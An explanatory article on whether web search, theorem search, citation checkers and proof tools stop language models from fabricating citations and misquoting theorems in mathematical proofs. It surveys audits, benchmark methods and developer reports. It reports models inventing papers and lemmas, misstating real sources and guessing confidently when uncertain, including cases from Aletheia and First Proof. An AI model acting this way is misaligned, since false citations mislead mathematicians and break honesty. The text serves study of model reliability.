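# Do web search and computational tools stop language models from fabricating citations and theorems in mathematics?

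## What a false citation in mathematics is, and why models produce them

A typical mathematics paper proves some steps and takes the rest from earlier work, with citations to show where each borrowed result appears and who proved it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write proofs with citations too, but some of those citations are false. Either the cited paper does not exist, or it does not contain the theorem the model attributes to it. Developers have tried to reduce these errors by connecting models to web search, theorem search engines, programs that check reference lists, and software that calculates or verifies proofs. Whether these tools help depends heavily on the type of error.

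### Four levels of error

Citation errors in mathematics fall into four levels, and each usually takes more work to catch than the one before:

1. A fabricated reference cites a work that does not exist.
2. A bibliographic error cites a real work with the wrong authors, title, year, venue or identifier.
3. A misquoted source is a real work to which the writer credits a result that it does not contain or states differently.
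4. A misapplied theorem is a real result, correctly quoted, that the writer uses where its hypotheses fail.

Another fault, the uncited premise, falls outside the scale because there is no citation to check. The writer asserts a non-trivial claim as well known without giving a proof or reference.

A single famous paper can illustrate all of these. Green and Tao, in *The primes contain arbitrarily long arithmetic progressions*, settled an old question about evenly spaced primes. An arithmetic progression is a sequence with equal gaps, such as 5, 11, 17, 23, 29, whose five terms are all prime. Their Theorem 1.1 states that the primes contain infinitely many progressions of length $k$, for every $k$. Theorem 1.2 extends this to dense subsets of the primes. Let $A$ be a set of primes with positive relative upper density, meaning

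$$\limsup_{N\to\infty} \frac{|A\cap[1,N]|}{\pi(N)} > 0,$$

where $\pi(N)$ is the number of primes up to $N$. Then $A$ also contains infinitely many progressions of every length. The condition requires $A$ to hold at least some fixed share of the primes up to $N$, for arbitrarily large $N$.

For level 1, a model might cite "Green and Tao, *The primes contain arbitrarily long arithmetic progressions II: an asymptotic count*, Annals of Mathematics, 2011". The authors, the journal and most of the title are real, but the paper does not exist.

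At level 2, the model gives the true title but the wrong co-author and journal. A reader who searches for the title still finds the paper. Errors in the year are harder to judge because a paper's preprint and published version can have different dates. *Some Fundamental Theorems in Mathematics* (2018) dates the work to 2004 and its publication to 2008, so a citation of the preprint with the earlier year is correct.

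For level 3, suppose every bibliographic detail is right, and the model cites the paper for the exact growth rate of the number of progressions. Hardy and Littlewood's conjecture of 1923 implies that the number of $k$-term progressions of primes up to $N$ is asymptotically $C_k N^2/\log^k N$, with an explicit constant $C_k$. That formula does stand in Green and Tao's introduction, next to the remark that "we do not come close to establishing this conjecture here". What Green and Tao prove is a lower bound of the same shape with a very small constant. A text search for the formula would therefore lead to the right paper and, for a hasty reader, to the wrong conclusion. (Green, Tao and Tamar Ziegler did establish the count in later papers, so the statement is true and only the attribution is false.)

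A Level 4 example needs a thin set of primes, such as 2, 5, 11, 23, 47, 97 and so on, where each term after the first is the smallest prime more than twice the previous one. The set is infinite, but it contains at most 29 of the roughly 51 million primes below a billion, and its share of the primes up to $N$ shrinks to zero as $N$ grows. A model that quotes Theorem 1.2 word for word and applies it to this set reaches a false conclusion. The set does not contain even three terms in progression, because any $a<b<c$ in the set satisfy $c>2b$, whereas a progression requires $c=2b-a$, which is less than $2b$.

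The same mistake can also produce a true statement. The primes of the form $x^2+y^2+1$ also have relative density zero, and they do contain progressions of every length, but this needed its own proof, given in *The Green-Tao theorem for primes of the form $x^2+y^2+1$* (2017). The density condition matters in Szemerédi's theorem too, which gives long progressions in any set of whole numbers with positive upper density. The primes have density zero among the whole numbers, so, as *The Green-Tao theorem* (2014) points out, Szemerédi's theorem does not immediately imply Green and Tao's.

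The same argument might contain an uncited premise such as "It is well known that every infinite set of primes contains three terms in arithmetic progression." The doubling set above refutes it, but the reader has no reference to look up.

### What each error does to a proof

If a citation gives the wrong year, the reader can still find the paper with a few extra minutes of searching. A false lemma is more serious because it leaves every later step that relies on it unsupported. For example, a proof that relies on the false claim that the doubling set contains a five-term progression fails even if the rest of the argument is correct.

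A fabricated or misquoted source leaves a step unsupported, but the step may still be true. Someone may be able to prove the missing claim or find it elsewhere, as with the count of progressions. Checking the reference list, including its page numbers, therefore doesn't establish whether the proof is correct. Most published figures cover the first two levels, which are the easiest to count and, in mathematics, often the least damaging.

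### Why a model fabricates references

A model works closed-book when it answers without tools, using only what it learned in training. It has no catalogue of papers to consult. It builds its answer piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. References follow a rigid pattern of surnames, year, title and journal, so a model can complete the pattern even if it learned nothing about a matching paper in training.

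*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) gives an example from marketing. When asked for recent papers on a method for ranking customers, GPT-4.1 returned a well-formed reference to a paper that does not exist. The journal, the start of the title and some of the author names came from different real publications.

Niimi then had GPT-4.1 produce 100 references on twenty topics in computer science and checked them by hand. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 described a real paper with some details wrong, and 17 matched nothing. Among the references to real papers, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count (correlation 0.75). Recall began to improve at around 90 citations, and beyond about 1,200 the model reproduced records almost word for word. These thresholds come from a small sample of one model's output in one field, so they may not hold elsewhere.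 The trend is still bad for mathematics, because the lemma a proof needs is often in a specialist paper that few people have cited.

A larger audit, Naser's *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), supports the same conclusion. Naser asked ten models for references in four fields, not including mathematics. Every model did worse when the prompt requested "recent and influential" works than when it requested "seminal and foundational" ones, by 19 percentage points overall. Naser also ran each prompt three times and found that 89% of the references a model gave at least twice matched a real work, compared with 29% of those it gave only once. This is what we would expect if models recall real papers and make up the rest. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that models rarely repeated fabrications already in circulation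 and generally made up different ones.

Weak memory explains why a model lacks the right reference, but not why it gives one anyway. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models guess because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, and declining earns zero, so guessing scores better however small $p$ is. If a wrong answer loses $c$ points, guessing scores better only when $p > c/(1+c)$, which means better than even odds for a one-point penalty. Kalai and colleagues therefore want existing benchmarks to be scored differently. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the people who rate answers during training often prefer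 confident answers to hedged ones.

Current models still often guess when they don't know the answer. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), tested OpenAI's newest models on factual questions across a broad range of topics. At maximum effort, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions that it could not answer correctly, and GPT-6.2 Sol on 55%. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported a fall in this rate from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, so the November Astra guesses somewhat more than its predecessor but much less than GPT-5.6 Sol. The test used general questions, not requests for references, so it doesn't directly measure how often models fabricate citations in proofs.

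*The Mathematician's Assistant* (Henkel, 2025) reviews a collection of over 5,000 proofs that models wrote for competition problems and human experts graded. Models from the first half of 2025 tended to give a faulty proof rather than say they could not solve the problem, even when the prompt told them to indicate uncertainty. Niimi's prompt similarly told GPT-4.1 to leave a field empty if unsure.

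### How often it happens

The oldest figures that researchers still quote come from Walters and Wilder, who in 2023 checked 636 references on 42 topics from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, models that are now long out of date. Naser recounts that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 43% of GPT-3.5's real references and 24% of GPT-4's had substantive errors, such as a wrong volume or page number.

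In Naser's audit of 69,557 references, by models mostly from 2025, the closed-book rate ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The older Claude Haiku 3.5 had a lower rate than Haiku 4.5, at 48.8%. Rates also varied by field, from 26.6% in language processing and AI to 50.1% in structural engineering. These rates mix levels 1 and 2, because the strict matching rule also rejects garbled references to real papers. Under a looser rule, the range drops to between 9.3% and 23.8%, and only 6.0% of the rejected references resembled no indexed work.

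The newest measurement comes from biomedicine. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* reports fabrication in 10.2% to 98.4% of responses, depending on the model. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%, and 31.8% of their responses were correct in every field checked. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, but it declined about half the prompts. That tradeoff is a good one for a proof, because a missing citation is easier to notice than a false one.

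Within level 2, the title is the part of a citation most often correct. Researchers disagree about which part is most often wrong. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports that it is the DOI, the permanent code that identifies an article. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) reports that it is the author names, and Niimi reports that it is the year. They may disagree partly because they define author errors differently. Niimi found that GPT-4.1 recalled first authors early, which is compatible with errors in the list of co-authors.

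Some of these references are published. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. From the increase in untraceable titles since before ChatGPT, they estimated that there were 146,932 non-existent citations in 2025, with the last months projected. On arXiv, the preprint server that most mathematicians use, the rate had reached 0.39% of references by August 2025.

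Zhao and colleagues chart mathematics as a separate field but do not state its rate in the text. The *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* defines this field as arXiv's mathematics and statistics sections together. They report markedly higher rates in the social sciences and computer science. Their method may miss fabrications in heavily mathematical papers, and it skips references that lack a title. It also covers only level 1. They think it is more common, and harder to detect, for a real source to be cited for a claim it does not make.

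The gap between 0.39% in papers and 11% or more in closed-book tests does not measure the effect of search tools, because people wrote many of the references in papers themselves and authors remove some of the false ones before posting.

### Which errors a tool could reach

A tool call is a request that the model writes to an outside program, such as a search engine or Python. The program's output comes back to the model as text. Retrieval means fetching outside documents and adding them to the model's input before or while it answers. In principle, the main kinds of tool can address the following errors.

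| Tool | Errors within reach | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup in a bibliographic database | Levels 1 and 2 | A record shows that a paper exists, not what it proves |
| Web search | Levels 1 and 2; level 3 if the page shows the theorem | Many results show only a title or an abstract |
| Theorem-level search, which returns single theorems and lemmas | Level 3 | Someone must still compare the hypotheses with the case at hand |
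| Citation checker, run after the text exists | Levels 1 and 2; level 3 if it opens the source | It sees only claims that carry a citation |
| Code and computer algebra | Some cases of level 4 and some uncited premises, through counterexamples | A finite calculation rarely settles a general claim |
| Proof assistant, which checks each step of a proof in a formal language | Level 4 and uncited premises | Someone must first translate the proof and the cited theorem |

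Errors in the first row may occur even when the model has a tool that could prevent them. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a model with a database connection may still corrupt the bibliographic data while it processes the search results, for example by giving the wrong year when the record was correct.

In the Green–Tao example, a database lookup reveals that the sequel is invented, and the text of the introduction shows that the claim about the count is false. Neither check catches the error about the doubling set, because the paper is real and the quotation is exact. Python could list the set's members up to a billion and find no progression among them, which should raise suspicion. But Theorem 1.2 is about what happens as $N$ grows without limit, and no finite list can settle that. A proof assistant would not accept the step without a proof that the set has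 positive relative density, which is impossible. It would not detect the mistake if the person who typed in Theorem 1.2 had left out the density condition.

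## How fabrication is counted, and how the count can mislead

Testing whether a tool reduces false citations requires counting them with and without the tool. In mathematics, a full count takes four steps. The auditor first extracts the references, then matches each one against bibliographic databases, which can detect fabricated references and bibliographic errors (levels 1 and 2). Detecting misquoted sources (level 3) requires reading each source to see whether it contains the claim, and detecting misapplied theorems (level 4) requires comparing each theorem's hypotheses with the proof. All four steps miss uncited premises, because the auditor checks only claims that carry a citation.

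### Extracting the references

Errors in extracting citations from papers can make a fabrication count badly wrong. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, first reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced to any source. A corrected version ten months later found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%.

The first version read the references from PDF files. When the PDF text lost the space between a DOI and the next word, the program treated both as one identifier, failed to find it, and recorded the reference as fabricated. It also mistook fragments of tables for references. None of the 939 citations it classed as phantoms was a fabricated reference. It extracted nothing from 16 of the papers, which contained nine of the 13 real fabrications. For the corrected version, İlter read the bibliographies from the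 LaTeX files that authors upload to arXiv. Auditors of mathematics can often do the same, since most mathematicians write in LaTeX.

### Matching them against databases

The auditor then looks up each entry. arXiv covers preprints, Crossref holds the records that publishers register with their DOIs, OpenAlex is a broad open index, and zbMATH Open indexes mathematics, including many older papers and books. Authors shorten and mistype titles, so programs have to accept near matches. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, audited 17,842 papers from language-processing conferences and scored the similarity of two titles $s_1$ and $s_2$ as

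$$1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)},$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one title into the other and $|s|$ is the length of a title. If no database title scored 0.9 or more, they checked the reference by hand.

Take the invented Green–Tao sequel, "The primes contain arbitrarily long arithmetic progressions II: an asymptotic count". It has 83 characters, 24 more than the real title, so the similarity is 0.71 and a threshold of 0.9 catches it. But some checkers, İlter's among them, allow for dropped subtitles by comparing only the part before the colon. That raises the score to 0.95, and the fake passes unless the program has a further safeguard. (İlter's also looks for a counterpart to each substantive word.)

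*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) used a much looser rule in a small audit of proofs. A program searched arXiv, took the top three results, and marked a citation as verified if any cited author's surname appeared in a result or if at least half of the title words matched. One proof credited a paper to Hill, Hopkins and "J. H. Ravenel". The topologist's initials are D. C., but the citation passed because the surname matched. It would also have passed if the search had returned any paper by someone called Hill. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee chose a lenient rule to find candidates for human review, and they noticed this case themselves. Still, a citation "verified" under such a rule should not be counted as correct in a fabrication rate. The invented sequel would pass both tests, since its authors are right and seven of its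 eleven title words match.

A strict rule has the opposite fault of raising false alarms. Sakai and colleagues flagged 2,950 papers and confirmed a fabrication in only 295 of them. Flags were correct about 5% of the time when a paper had one flagged reference and 61% of the time when it had four. *Detecting Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Model Outputs* (Misra and Udandarao, 2026) reports the same tradeoff in a pilot on about 200 references. Exact lookup caught around 65% of the fabrications. Adding approximate search raised this to 75% but caused false alarms when titles and authors were similar.

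No threshold deals with what İlter calls chimeric references, which combine parts of real publications into one that does not exist. One cites Self-Refine, a 2023 paper on language models, with the correct arXiv number but invented authors and extra words in the title. The number leads to a real paper, so the reference appears genuine. Comparing authors helps only if a search for the altered title still finds the real paper. It exposed two of the nine chimeric references in the audit.

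A failed search does not by itself show that a citation is fabricated. The database may block automated queries or not have indexed the work. İlter therefore recorded "not checked" separately from "not found", and located by hand 19 real works that were missing from the indexes. Such gaps are probably more common in mathematics, where proofs often rely on old books, theses and lecture notes.

Auditors also disagree about how wrong a reference has to be to count as fabricated. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, counts a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches find no valid record and the entry contains demonstrably fabricated details. Sakai and colleagues also count references that resemble a real paper but have at least two key details wrong. The choice of definition can greatly change the measured rate. For Niimi's list from GPT-4.1,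 the rate is 17% if only untraceable references count and 85% if references with wrong details count too.

### Judging what the source says

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that reaches level 3. A program extracts claims with their citations, fetches the cited page or PDF, and gives separate verdicts on the reference and the content. In one example, the model correctly cites the paper that introduced SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, but describes the questions as covering time-sensitive knowledge. The paper requires answers that do not change over time.

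Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Re²Math*, go on to level 4. They give a model a proof that breaks off just before a citation and ask for a source $d$ and a theorem $K$ that supplies the next step. The answer counts only if

$$\mathrm{Ground}(d,K)=1 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Suff}(K\mid C,\Delta)=1.$$

The first condition means that the source supports the statement. The second means that the statement, given the context $C$, justifies the missing step $\Delta$. Green and Tao's Theorem 1.2, quoted exactly but applied to the doubling set, would meet the first condition and fail the second. The same lemma often appears in several places, so any adequate source counts, even if the original author didn't cite it.

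Both benchmarks leave the verdicts to a language model, so their rates are only as good as its judgment. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students label more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions:

| Comparison | Agreement on the reference | Agreement on the content |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| Model judge with the students' consensus | 97.0% | 87.9% |

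The model was as reliable as a person at checking whether a reference was correct, but about one in eight of its verdicts on content differed from the students'. An error of that size can hide a difference of a few percentage points between two systems.

Lyu and colleagues report better figures for mathematics, with 100% agreement on grounding and 98.1% on sufficiency over 156 outputs. However, a single annotator confirmed verdicts that an assistant had prepared, which is a much weaker test than labelling from scratch. In all three disagreements on sufficiency, the model judge accepted a theorem that was not sufficient.

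### Testing web addresses

Models with search often cite web addresses, which a program can test cheaply. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* defines three terms:

- A non-resolving address returns an error or fails to connect.
- A stale address is non-resolving, but the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, holds a copy.
- A hallucinated address is non-resolving and has no copy in the archive.

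The paper presents its hallucination rates as "conservative lower bounds". To see whether they are, let $F$ be the number of addresses that the model really invented. The test then reports

$$H = F - m + u + e.$$

Here $m$ is the number of invented addresses that the test misses, $u$ is the number of real pages that disappeared before anyone archived them, and $e$ is the number of unarchived working pages that the program wrongly counts as dead. $H$ is a lower bound only if $u+e\le m$.

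The paper's argument does not establish that its rate is a lower bound. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that pages missing from the archive inflate the count of hallucinated addresses, yet it lists this among the reasons for a lower bound. The program also counts addresses that fail to connect as dead, although a check of 65 of them in a real browser found that about half belonged to working sites. However, the program leaves out addresses on sites that block automated visitors, mostly academic publishers. Some of these may well be invented, because 84% of those in the browser check still showed only a paywall or a block page. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than the published one. İlter's first version also called its 17.0% a lower bound, but the corrected version withdraws the claim.

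For the larger of its two data sets, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* took the web addresses from the search tools' own records rather than from the text of the answers. A dead address in those records may come from an outdated search index, in which case the model invented nothing. A working address shows only that some page exists, and that page may have nothing to do with the claim.

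### Rates, ratios and raw counts

Suppose an experiment produces $N$ answers with $C$ citations in total, of which $F$ are false. The usual measures are

$$r=\frac{F}{C},\qquad a=\frac{\text{answers with at least one false citation}}{N},\qquad R=\frac{r_{\text{off}}}{r_{\text{on}}},$$

that is, the rate per citation, the rate per answer, and the reduction ratio between the tool switched off and switched on.

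The percentage of citations that are false and the percentage of papers with at least one false citation can differ greatly. If each citation had an independent 1% chance of being false, a paper with 40 citations would contain at least one false citation with probability $1-0.99^{40}$, or 33%. In practice, errors cluster. İlter's 13 fabrications fell in four of the 50 papers, whereas a random spread over papers of equal length would have affected about 11. Converting one rate into the other reliably therefore requires the underlying data.

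The reduction ratio hides how much the model cites. In this made-up example, a model writes 100 proofs under each of three conditions:

| Condition | Citations | False | Correct | Rate per citation | Proofs with a false citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 500 | 100 | 400 | 20% | 60 |
| Search, long reference lists | 3,000 | 240 | 2,760 | 8% | 85 |
| Search, short reference lists | 100 | 8 | 92 | 8% | 8 |

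Both search conditions have a reduction ratio of 2.5, but with long lists the reader faces 240 false citations instead of 100, and more of the proofs contain at least one. With short lists, almost all the false citations disappear, but so do most of the correct ones. Every measure in the table except the number of correct citations then improves, even if the proofs still depend on the same borrowed results and the model has just omitted hundreds of citations to them.

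This problem also affects real comparisons. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, GPT-5.1 gave 46.4 web addresses per question in the main test but only 11.1 when it could call an address checker. The shorter list would have reduced the number of bad addresses even if the checker had done nothing.

Fan and colleagues judge five randomly chosen claims from each answer, so that a model gains little by saying less, at least while it makes five claims. But the score then doesn't reflect how many false claims an answer contains. An answer with fifty claims gets the same score as one with five if the same share is false. The sample also excludes claims without a citation.

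### Why most alarms can be false

A checker's usefulness depends heavily on how common fakes are. Suppose it flags 95% of fake references (its sensitivity, $s$) and leaves alone 97% of real ones (its specificity, $t$). If a share $p$ of the references is fake, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{sp}{sp+(1-t)(1-p)}.$$

In a list of 1,000 references with 300 fakes, the checker flags 285 fakes and 21 real works, so 93% of the references it flags are fake. In a list of 1,000 with ten fakes, it flags on average 9.5 fakes and 29.7 real works, so only 24% are fake. If 0.39% of the references are fake, the rate that Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv, the figure falls to 11%.

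The share of references flagged is also a poor estimate of the fabrication rate. When 1% of references are fake, this checker flags 3.9%. An auditor who knows $s$ and $t$ can recover the fabrication rate $p$ from the flagged share $q$ with $p=(q+t-1)/(s+t-1)$, but a small error in $t$ can change the result a lot. If the specificity is actually 96.5%, the same flagged share implies a rate of just under 0.5%.

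A specificity of 97% may be too optimistic. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five checkers on 104 references from three documents, and each wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the 71 real ones. Some evaluations cannot measure such errors. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) tests a checker only on confirmed fakes, so a program that flagged every reference would get a perfect score.

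*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests real references as well as fake ones and shows how much the choice of test set matters. One test set mixes 3,586 real references with 2,500 fakes, made by altering the title, authors or other details of real references. The other contains 2,889 real and 467 false references collected from actual manuscripts and public records. At least two authors reviewed each label, but they dropped the cases they could not agree on and give no agreement statistic. The labels cover only levels 1 and 2.

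On the constructed set, GPT-5.2 flagged none of the real references. On the set from actual manuscripts, it flagged 1,379 of the 2,889 real references, and the share of its flags that were correct fell from 100% to 21%. The share fell because GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged real references, which are messier and less complete in actual manuscripts. The lower share of fakes cannot explain the fall, because a checker that never flagged a real reference would stay at 100% however rare the fakes were.

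Shi and colleagues argue that their constructed fakes resemble natural ones because the commercial checker GPTZero caught 72% of the fakes in each set. But that comparison omits the real references, of which GPTZero wrongly flagged 17% in one set and 47% in the other. Their own checker wrongly flagged only 3.8% and 5.2%. Yet if it performed as it did on actual manuscripts, in a literature where 1% of references are fake, only about 16% of the references it flagged would be fake.

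### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test of search compares a model's answers with search on and off while keeping everything else the same, including the model version, the prompts, and the limits on length and reasoning. Fan and colleagues come close to this with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. But in their conversations another model writes the follow-up questions in response to earlier answers, so after the first turn the questions are no longer identical in the two conditions.

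The number of citations must also be comparable. The experimenter can ask for a reference at each step that relies on someone else's result, or publish the counts of correct citations, false citations and uncited premises alongside the rates.

Mathematicians who know the subfield should judge the results without knowing which condition produced them. Someone must first remove links and formatting that reveal whether the model used search. Two judges should work independently and report their agreement before they discuss the cases. Using a model as the judge is a particular risk, because it can open the web pages that search returns more easily than an old monograph cited from memory. Fan and colleagues had to leave out Gemini with search because their judge could not open its links.

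Choosing the questions is harder. If a question comes from a published paper, the model may find that paper and copy its reference, so the question mostly tests lookup. Lyu and colleagues limit the search to works dated no later than the paper behind the question, and they do not accept that paper as a source. Even so, in two of the outputs they audited, the model had picked that paper or a work with the same title. They also allow every model one query and one opened source, which makes the models comparable with each other, but they do not test the models without search. Lemmas from unpublished work would be safer, provided the results they need are already in the literature.

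Finally, an experiment needs about 900 citations in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the fabrication rate from 5% to 2.5% at the usual 5% significance level. The audit by Banerjee and Bhattacharjee had 22 citations. An experiment would need more than 900 per condition if errors cluster within proofs.

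## Web search inside systems that write mathematical proofs

The published evidence on search in proof-writing systems falls well short of that standard. It consists mainly of one laboratory's account of its own system and of experts' reports on a few dozen proofs.

### One search, step by step

Suppose a model is writing a proof that requires the number of $k$-term progressions among the primes up to $N$. Searching for the answer takes six steps, and any of them can produce a false citation.

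1. The model reaches a claim that it cannot prove and writes a tool call. It may instead write "by standard arguments", or cite a paper from memory, and then no search takes place.
2. The call contains a query, such as "asymptotic number of arithmetic progressions in the primes". The choice of words matters, because the same result may have another name in another field.
3. The search engine returns titles and short extracts. One extract might show the conjectured formula from Green and Tao's introduction, but not their remark that they do not prove it.
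4. The model either opens the paper or relies on the extract. If it opens the paper and reads far enough, it finds the remark and can search again for the later papers that do prove the formula. A paywall, or a limit on how much text the model can take in, may prevent this.
5. The model restates the theorem in the notation of its own proof. A hypothesis can drop out here, such as the density condition in Green and Tao's Theorem 1.2.
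6. The model writes the citation. It may give the wrong theorem number, confuse two papers, or leave the reference out. An expert grader for *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of university-level proofs, noted that OpenAI's o3-deep-research had identified the right result for one problem, but that its answer was cut off and lacked the correct reference.

By step 3 the model has a real title and real authors to copy, so search should reduce fabricated references and bibliographic errors even if the model never opens a paper. Whether the model misquotes a source depends on steps 4 and 5. If it stops at the extracts, it may replace an invented paper with a real one that does not contain the theorem.

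### What Google DeepMind found with Aletheia

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, Google DeepMind's agent for research mathematics. Aletheia runs on Gemini Deep Think, a version of Google's Gemini model that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. Its Generator drafts a solution, its Verifier looks for flaws, and its Reviser repairs them. The cycle repeats until the Verifier approves the solution or Aletheia reaches a limit on attempts. Aletheia writes in ordinary mathematical prose rather than a formal language, and can use Google Search, a web browser and Python.

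The team separated the Verifier from the Generator because the model could recognise flaws in a finished solution that it had missed while writing it. Aletheia can also return no solution. It answered fewer than 60% of a set of PhD-level exercises, and more than 82% of those answers were correct. An agent that declines hard problems will also produce fewer false citations, regardless of how much its search tool helps.

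Feng and colleagues describe three conditions. Without tools, the model hallucinated often, "primarily in the form of spurious citations" and less often through wrong calculations. Internet access alone was "insufficient" to fix this. After extensive training in tool use, search and browsing substantially reduced the number of citations with invented titles or authors. The errors that remained were mostly subtler ones, in which the paper exists but the model misstates its results. (Python brought only a marginal improvement in calculations.)

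They do not explain why access alone was not enough. Perhaps an untrained model often skips step 1 and cites from memory, or stops at the extracts in step 3.

The paper gives one example of each kind of error. In the first, a model without search had to prove or disprove that the pretzel knot $P(-3,5,13)$ has infinite order in the smooth concordance group, a group in which mathematicians add knots together. The model derived its answer from "Theorem 3.1" of a nonexistent paper, "Ozsváth-Szabó and Rasmussen invariants of some pretzel knots", which it attributed to C. Livingston and S. Naik and cited with a journal, volume, year and page range. Livingston and Naik did publish an article in the same journal in 2006 whose title ends in "doubled knots" instead of "some pretzel knots", so the reference is probably a chimera of the kind İlter found.

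Earlier Gemini models also invented citations. *Proof or Bluff* (2025), an evaluation on the 2025 USA Math Olympiad, describes fake citations as a common failure of Gemini 2.5 Pro. One of the invented papers had an emoji in its title. The model cited these papers even though Olympiad problems do not require any research literature.

The second example comes from a model trained to use tools. The question concerns the divisors $1=d_1<\dots<d_{\tau(n)}=n$ of a whole number $n$. Let $\tau_\perp(n)$ be the number of neighbouring pairs $d_i,d_{i+1}$ with no common factor, and let $\omega(n)$ be the number of different primes that divide $n$. Does $\tau_\perp(n)/\omega(n)$ tend to infinity for almost all $n$? The model relied on a "classical result by Galambos (1976)", according to which the prime factors $p_1<p_2<\dots$ of almost every $n$ satisfy

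$$p_j>p_1p_2\cdots p_{j-1}\quad\text{for all } j>j_0,$$

where $j_0$ is a fixed number. Galambos's paper, "The sequences of prime divisors of integers", is real, but it does not contain this result.

The claim that the model's proof relied on is false, so no correct paper could contain it. Suppose $n$ has three prime factors $a<b<c$ between $y$ and $y^2$. Then $ab>y^2\ge c$, so the inequality fails at $c$. On average, a whole number has about $\log 2\approx 0.69$ prime factors between $y$ and $y^2$, however large $y$ is, and about 3% of numbers have three or more. The ranges from $y$ to $y^2$, from $y^2$ to $y^4$ and so on behave almost independently, and more of these ranges lie below a larger number. Almost every $n$ therefore has such a triple beyond its first $j_0$ prime factors.

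### How much the Aletheia report can support

The claim of a substantial reduction comes from the developer, and Feng and colleagues give no error rates, sample size or table comparing the three conditions. The two printed examples answer different questions, so they can't show a before-and-after change. The model also received extra training, which may have changed how often it cites anything. The paper compares Aletheia with plain Deep Think, which solved 8 of 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had solved, but that comparison counts correct solutions, not citations, and the two systems differ in more than search.

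Google DeepMind has published Aletheia's prompts and outputs, so an outsider could count the false citations that remain. The paper does not mention a matching set of outputs from the same model without search. Unless one exists, nobody outside the company can calculate how many fewer false citations the model produces with search.

Feng and colleagues also write that, even with search, the model tends to "fabricate or misrepresent results from legitimate references" to support a solution. This half of the finding deserves more trust than the other, because a developer has little reason to exaggerate its own system's faults. *QED* (2026), a paper from outside Google, reports a "high percentage" of faulty citations in research-level proofs by Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.5 when no separate program checked them.

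### The first round of First Proof

Independent evidence comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test models on problems from their own unpublished research. For the first round, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (*First Proof*, 2026) released ten questions whose answers had not appeared online. In early February 2026 they tried the questions on GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think with two prompts, one that left the models free to search the web and one that told them not to.

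This could have been the missing comparison, but the mathematicians commented on the best answers and did not count citations. The second prompt also left search switched on and relied on an instruction that a model might ignore.

The worst fabrications came in Question 5, in algebraic topology. Andrew Blumberg, who contributed the question, reports that several runs cited nonexistent lemmas attributed to Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel. One run invented an entire paper and credited the result to it. He does not say which prompt these runs used, so the model that invented the paper may have been able to search the web or may have been told not to.

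On Question 1, GPT-5.2 Pro misdescribed a real and relevant source on the web. Martin Hairer had posted a note on his homepage with a very short sketch of the proof, and the model quoted the note and claimed that it contained a detailed proof. In other runs, the model started from a false premise about the same mathematical object and reasoned correctly from it to a false answer. The best attempt at Question 2 had a similar fault. It appealed to a "standard Howe-vector existence result", but Paul Nelson, who set the question, points out that the condition it claims can never hold.

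For Question 7, Shmuel Weinberger compared one answer from each prompt and found the same false statement in both. It was Theorem 4 in the answer written without internet access and Lemma 5 in the one written with it. The statement concerns the Lefschetz number, which topologists use to detect fixed points, and sliding the whole real line to one side is a counterexample. The option to search did not remove the error here, but one pair of answers cannot show how often that happens.

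Models with web search can also omit citations they should include. For Question 10, Tammy Kolda judged the best model answer to be better than her own solution. She then searched for "subsampled kronecker product matvec" and found the answer's main idea in an existing paper that the model had not cited.

### Citations in Aletheia's answers

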